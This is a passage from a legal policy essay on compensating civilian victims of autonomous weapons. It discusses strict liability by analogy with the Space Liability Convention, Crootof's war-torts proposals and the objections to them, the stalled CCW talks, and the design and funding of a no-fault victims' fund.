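States have already accepted strict liability in the Space Liability Convention of 1972. A state that launches an object into space must pay for damage the object does on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, whether or not anyone was careless. Launching a satellite is lawful, so the duty to pay does not imply that the state did wrong. If the object hits another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if it was at fault. The convention also has a defence resembling Crootof's, which applies to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

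The best-known claim arose after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, claimed C$6 million and settled for C$3 million in 1981. The Soviet Union did not admit liability.

The convention would not solve every problem that Crootof identifies. Only states can claim under it, it gives nothing to the launching state's own nationals, and its claims commissions can make a binding award only if both sides have agreed to be bound. It was probably also easier to agree on than a war torts treaty would be. A falling satellite may land almost anywhere, so any government could imagine being the claimant, whereas a state with a large arsenal of autonomous weapons expects to be the defendant. And the convention supports the 2016 proposal better than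 the 2022 one, because it deals with accidents rather than harm that a state expected to cause.

Crootof also finds encouragement in NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces, which lets people in the host country claim for harm that foreign troops do there. However, the agreement's main claims rules stop applying to war damage once NATO is at war. The allies were willing to pay for traffic accidents and stray shells on exercises, but not for the harm that war torts would cover.

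### Objections and replies

A company takes care because losses come out of its profits, but a government pays with taxpayers' money, often from a central fund, so the $25,000 payment may not affect the officer who orders one more mission. Crootof herself doubted in 2022 that liability would directly make states more careful, and Abraham's research on liability for combat supports her doubt. Both still expect indirect effects. For example, claims would produce better information about how civilians are harmed, which might shame a government or help its military correct a fault. A treaty could strengthen the incentive by charging the armed service that fielded the weapon. Victims would still be compensated even if none of this made states more careful.

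Some critics fear that a state able to pay for dead civilians will feel entitled to kill them. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". The fear seems misplaced for lawful collateral damage, because the law already permits those deaths without requiring payment. It is more serious for unlawful attacks. Crootof replies that prosecutors could still bring charges, but a payment can end a dispute before anyone rules on whether the attack was lawful, as it did over the Iranian airliner. Negotiators could require a state to acknowledge a violation as well as pay for it, but that would bring back the blame that Crootof hoped to separate from payment.

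Yaël Ronen's *Avoid or compensate?* examines a rule close to strict liability for incidental harm and concludes that it would probably disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. One danger is that it would reward fighters who hide among civilians. If a militia puts a rocket launcher beside a clinic, the attacker must hold its fire or pay for every patient it kills, while the militia pays nothing. A contributory negligence defense would not solve this problem, because the patients did not choose the risk.

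It would be better to compensate the patients in full and let the attacker recover a share from whoever put them in danger. Under a similar rule for collisions in the Space Liability Convention, a third state hit by the wreckage can claim the whole sum from either launching state, and the two then divide the cost according to fault. Few militias would pay their share, so the objection still has some force against the 2022 proposal. It matters less for the 2016 proposal, because the drone that mistook the farmer's truck for a missile launcher would have made the same error even if no enemy had been hiding.

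Abraham objects to the reasoning behind the 2022 proposal. Crootof points out that people may lawfully own dogs, build reservoirs and put on firework displays, and may still have to pay if someone gets hurt. Abraham answers that the dog's owner pays because the bite is a wrong, even though owning the dog is lawful. In peacetime nobody may seriously injure another person without consent or authority, so when a very dangerous activity causes harm, the law can treat the harm itself as a sign of fault. In war, people have authority to injure others, so a rule that treated every civilian loss as a wrong would contradict humanitarian law.

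The contradiction goes away if the treaty doesn't call lawful deaths wrongs, just as the space convention requires payment for damage from lawful launches without condemning them. The remaining disagreement is whether a state should pay for harm it had a right to cause. Crootof finds it troubling that civilians must bear the loss when an attacker decides that a target is worth their lives. She seems right, because permission to cause a loss does not settle who should bear it. In 2022 she also suggested two parallel systems, one for claims based on fault and one that pays regardless of fault. Abraham calls this conclusion apt but thinks it turns a new liability regime into general advice to borrow from tort law.

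Abraham also criticizes the 2022 article for not saying who may bring a claim. A scheme meant to protect civilians would be weaker if only governments could bring claims. Abraham would still leave international claims to states, so Crootof's suggestion of representative plaintiffs remains more practical for a family whose own government has abandoned it.

### The talks in Geneva

The CCW is the obvious place to negotiate a treaty, and its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states would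 have accepted a one-year deadline. But any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block an agreement.

The text grew weaker through the final night. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so it was replaced with "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. States agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to an advocacy group, blames both Russia and the United States. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including these two. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see it less favourably.

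Under an earlier draft, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". Such an instrument could restate the duty to repair unlawful harm without much controversy. The CCW's expert group had already agreed in 2022 that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act involving an autonomous weapon. Strict liability, however, would be new law, and two of the states most likely to owe compensation could veto it.

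Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will have to negotiate elsewhere, as they did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That route suits a ban better than a liability scheme, because a ban can stigmatize a weapon and so put pressure even on states that don't join. A liability treaty would have no one to collect compensation from if the states that use the weapon refused to join.

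States have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, and few have entered into force. Crootof knew this record was discouraging, but she expected autonomous weapons to be different. She thought a terrible accident would make people demand that someone be held accountable, and that governments without a liability regime would come under pressure to stretch the criminal law instead. The school strike at Minab has not yet pushed governments towards either course, though an accident caused by a machine alone might provoke a stronger reaction.

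A treaty covering all civilian harm in war is therefore very unlikely. The narrower 2016 rule has a better chance, especially if its drafters limited it to machine errors and dropped the requirement to prove a violation. Allies could adopt it for weapons they field together, or one government could accept it by statute for its own forces, and neither step would need Russia's consent.

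## Paying victims from a no-fault fund

A no-fault fund can pay victims without a state agreeing to be the defendant, which even a narrow war torts treaty requires. The fund needs only money and a rule for paying it out. A victim's family would only have to show that an autonomous weapon killed their relative.

### Who has proposed one

Almost nobody has proposed a no-fault fund for victims of autonomous weapons, and no government appears to have done so. The fullest description comes from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, which outlined the idea in 2015 in order to reject it. Under their outline, victims or their relatives would file a claim with the government that used the weapon. The two groups took the idea from the American vaccine-injury programme and proposals for self-driving cars.

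Other proposals overlap with this one but cover different people. Some European legal scholars want a fund for harm caused by civilian AI systems, where the defendant would otherwise be a company. Other proposals would cover all civilians harmed in war, whatever the weapon. In *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*, Smart (2010) would compensate every civilian victim regardless of negligence, particularly when a powerful state attacks a much weaker one that did not start the conflict.

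Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, argues from domestic law for prompt payment to individuals for both lawful and unlawful harm. Since 1951, French courts have made the state pay when a police operation injures a bystander, even if the police did nothing wrong. The rationale is that the public benefits from the operation and so should share the loss. Reisman argues that a foreign civilian has an even stronger claim, because she bears the injury and gets none of the benefit.

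### From claim to payment

Most of what a fund needs already exists in other schemes. The farmer's family would fill in a short form stating who he was, how they were related to him, and when and where he died. They would attach whatever evidence they had, such as a death certificate, photographs, metal fragments or statements from neighbours.

Investigators would then gather satellite images and medical records and ask the state concerned for its targeting logs. They should not work for that state. Reisman warns that letting the military that caused the injury set the compensation "may add insult to injury", and would give the task to a neutral body such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. The International Criminal Court's Trust Fund for Victims offers another model. It has its own secretariat, board and accounts, according to the Public International Law & Policy Group's *Supporting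 the Victims of Atrocity Crimes* (2023).

The fund could set awards individually or pay a fixed sum. The American fund for victims of the September 11 attacks set them individually, based largely on lost income, and by early 2004 its awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to $6.9 million. That method is slow, and it would give a farmer's family a small fraction of what a banker's family received. A fixed sum for each death and a scale for injuries would be quicker and harder to manipulate, though the same sum would support a family for much longer in Yemen than in Finland.

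A no-fault fund could collect contributions the way the international oil-spill fund does, which charges companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. The equivalent would be a levy on governments that buy autonomous weapons. The oil-spill fund does not pay for damage caused by war. This exclusion is common, but a weapons fund would have to cover such damage.

The drafters must also decide whether a family that takes the money can still sue. Families who accepted September 11 awards had to agree not to sue the airlines, the owners of the World Trade Center or New York City. According to a FindLaw column, the scheme began as a way to protect the airlines. The farmer's family would lose almost nothing by giving up a claim against the US government, because American courts would dismiss it anyway. They would lose more by giving up a claim against the drone's manufacturer,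 now that *Hencely* has narrowed contractors' immunity. It would be fairer to let the family take the money and still sue, and to deduct the payment from any damages they later won. But manufacturers would then have little reason to contribute to the fund, so governments would have to pay for it.

### Which weapon killed him

A no-fault rule still requires proof of what caused the death. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that autonomous machines have killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Both armies there fly many drones. A drone may follow a pilot's commands for most of its flight and choose a target itself only at the end, for instance after jamming cuts the radio link. The wreckage may show which model it was, but not whether a person or the software chose the target. A surviving log would show this, but the army that holds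 it may not want to share it.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also describes many of these weapons as black boxes whose behavior outsiders cannot explain. That would defeat a negligence claim, but it matters much less for a no-fault fund, because payment depends on what the weapon did, not why.

The vaccine programme partly solves the problem of proof. If a claimant's injury fits the programme's table of injuries and time limits, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. A weapons fund could presume that an autonomous weapon caused a death if a member state was using such weapons there at the time. The state could then produce its logs to rebut the presumption, or keep them secret and let the fund pay. This would work only if states told the fund, at least in confidence, where they were operating, and some would refuse.

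If two armies were using similar drones, the fund might never learn whose drone killed a victim. European Union law requires each member state to have a body that compensates people hurt by unidentified vehicles. A weapons fund could do the same for victims of unidentified weapons, because the money would come from a common pool.

Whether the weapon was acting autonomously is harder to establish, so the drafters would do better not to make payment depend on it. The fund could cover any weapon able to select and attack targets by itself, whatever mode it was in. This broader rule would have covered the victims aboard the Iranian airliner, and a government could not escape it by having a soldier approve each attack.

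The broader rule makes it harder to justify refusing to compensate a family whose relative was killed by an ordinary artillery shell. Supporters of a special fund can argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap and that states are choosing to introduce a new risk, but neither argument concerns what the family lost. Crewed aircraft can also shift danger from soldiers to civilians, as uncrewed weapons do. Reisman describes a pilot who flies higher to avoid ground fire and is therefore more likely to hit civilians.

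The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions requires each member state to help cluster munition victims on its own territory, and forbids discrimination between them and people injured in other ways. In principle, a compensation fund should also treat victims equally, whatever injured them. The best reason to begin with autonomous weapons is that governments are more likely to accept a fund that costs little, and they could extend it to other victims later.

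### Lessons from three schemes

| Scheme | Basis for payment | Source of money | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine-injury programme | Injury caused by a vaccine, with no finding of fault | Tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | More than $5 billion since 1988; $250,000 for a death |
| UN Compensation Commission (Kuwait) | Losses from Iraq's unlawful invasion | Iraqi oil exports, at first up to 30% of their value | $52.4 billion for about 1.5 million claims |
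| Register of Damage and claims commission for Ukraine | Losses from Russia's unlawful acts | Not settled when states signed the commission's treaty | More than 80,000 claims by December 2025 |

Only the vaccine programme is a no-fault scheme. Claims that fall outside its injury table depend on disputed medical evidence and can take years. A weapons fund without a strong presumption of causation would probably face similar delays.

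The Kuwait scheme was based on wrongdoing, but the Security Council declared Iraq liable in 1991, so individual claimants had to prove only their losses. The rules covered harm from military operations by either side, so a family in Kuwait did not have to show whose bomb had killed a relative. The commission required only simple documents to pay $2,500 for a death or serious injury, up to $10,000 per family, and people with larger losses could claim more. It also gave individuals priority over companies and governments.

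Iraqi civilians generally could not claim from the Kuwait commission, even if a coalition bomb had killed their children. A no-fault fund would pay families on both sides. But the commission could rely on oil revenue because the Security Council had power over Iraq's exports. Even with that revenue, the commission did not make its last payment until 2022. The council could not impose such terms on Russia or the United States, which can veto its decisions.

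Ukraine's scheme is also based on wrongdoing. The Register of Damage opened for claims in April 2024, but it only records them. In December 2025 more than 30 countries and the European Union signed a treaty to create a commission to assess the claims and set awards. The treaty takes effect only after 25 ratifications, and it does not specify how awards would be funded. Frozen Russian state assets are the obvious source, but Hathaway, Mills and Poston explain in *War Reparations* (2023) that seizing them would conflict with sovereign immunity.

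If the drone that killed the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was Russian, their families could register the deaths without showing that the drone chose its own target. They might then wait years for payment. Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* adds that governments tend to spend reparations on the general good, such as rebuilding schools and hospitals, which does little for people with devastating personal losses. A weapons fund should therefore collect money before it invites claims, and pay families directly.

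### An invented budget

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose autonomous weapons kill 300 civilians in a year and the fund pays $150,000 for each death, a total of $45 million. Member states spend $10 billion on the weapons, and a 0.5% levy on that spending raises $50 million. That leaves $5 million for investigators and offices, and nothing for the injured. Paying 600 injured people an average of $25,000 would cost another $15 million and raise the levy to 0.65%.

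The levy would still be small, but the number of deaths would vary from year to year. The loss of one airliner carrying 290 people would add $43.5 million, nearly doubling that year's payments for deaths, so the fund would need a reserve or the right to borrow.

A levy on purchases also charges states based on what they buy, regardless of the deaths they cause. The next table divides the 300 deaths among three hypothetical states and leaves out injuries.

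| State | Purchases | Levy at 0.5% | Deaths caused | Charge at $150,000 a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 billion | $30 million | 60 | $9 million |
| B | $3 billion | $15 million | 30 | $4.5 million |
| C | $1 billion | $5 million | 210 | $31.5 million |

Under the levy, State C pays $5 million although its weapons cause $31.5 million of the payments, and A and B cover the difference. C's levy does not change if its weapons kill one more civilian, but C would pay another $150,000 for that death if the fund charged each state for the deaths it causes.

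Charging states in this way would again give a defendant a reason to dispute the facts. The fund should therefore pay the family first and recover the money from the state afterwards, so the family does not have to wait for the dispute to end. The levy would then need to cover only running costs and the deaths the fund could not attribute to anyone. If those deaths were a fifth of the total, compensation for them would cost $9 million, and a levy of 0.14% would be enough.

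This arrangement is close to strict liability, except that the state pays the fund and the fund pays the victim. It may not make states much more careful, since Smart finds that economic analysis predicts only a minimal effect on risk. The stronger reason for it is that A and B should not have to pay for C's record.

### Would governments join, and should they?

Human Rights Watch and Harvard found it hard to imagine many governments adopting a no-fault scheme, and later events support their doubt. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The opponents include some of the states whose money a fund would need most, and supporting a treaty does not commit a government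 to financing a fund. If states responsible for 80% of the purchases in the invented budget stayed out, the levy would raise $10 million, enough to compensate for 66 deaths.

One attraction of a fund for a reluctant government is that it can pay a predictable sum without admitting anything. The United States paid on similar terms for the Iranian airliner it shot down in 1988 and in its condolence payments. But it chose when to pay in those cases, and joining a fund would remove that choice.

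The two organisations also argued that no-fault schemes usually exist to support dangerous products that society values, such as vaccines, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be worth their risks. This is a good argument against shielding manufacturers from lawsuits in return for their contributions, but a weak one against paying victims. Many countries compensate victims of violent crime from public money without implying approval of the crime.

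Critics' most serious objection is that payment is not accountability, which they say requires deterrence, moral blame and recognition that someone has wronged the victim. A fund that pays without a finding of fault cannot assign blame, but it can pay for a funeral, medical care or lost wages within months, while a trial may take a decade or never happen. Prosecutors can still charge a reckless commander after the fund has paid, and a court can still hear a claim based on fault.

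The fund could offer some recognition by publishing its investigators' findings. However, a military would be less willing to hand over its logs if it expected prosecutors to use them. If the military refused, the presumption about causation would protect the family's payment, but the family might never learn what had happened.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also written with the Harvard clinic, still argues that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. It discusses victims' right to a remedy, including compensation, but neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier objections to a no-fault scheme. In 2015 the two organisations wanted to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons, meaning those without meaningful human control. They now want a treaty that bans those weapons and any that target people, and regulates the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional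 Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (September 2026) welcomed a CCW draft that combined prohibitions with regulations.

A fund for victims seems compatible with a ban on autonomous weapons, since the cluster munitions treaty bans a weapon and also requires help for the people it has injured. Campaigners may still fear that a fund would make autonomous weapons respectable and weaken the case for banning them. But even the treaty that Human Rights Watch now wants would leave some of these weapons in lawful use. They would sometimes kill civilians by mistake, and the victims' families would still need compensation.
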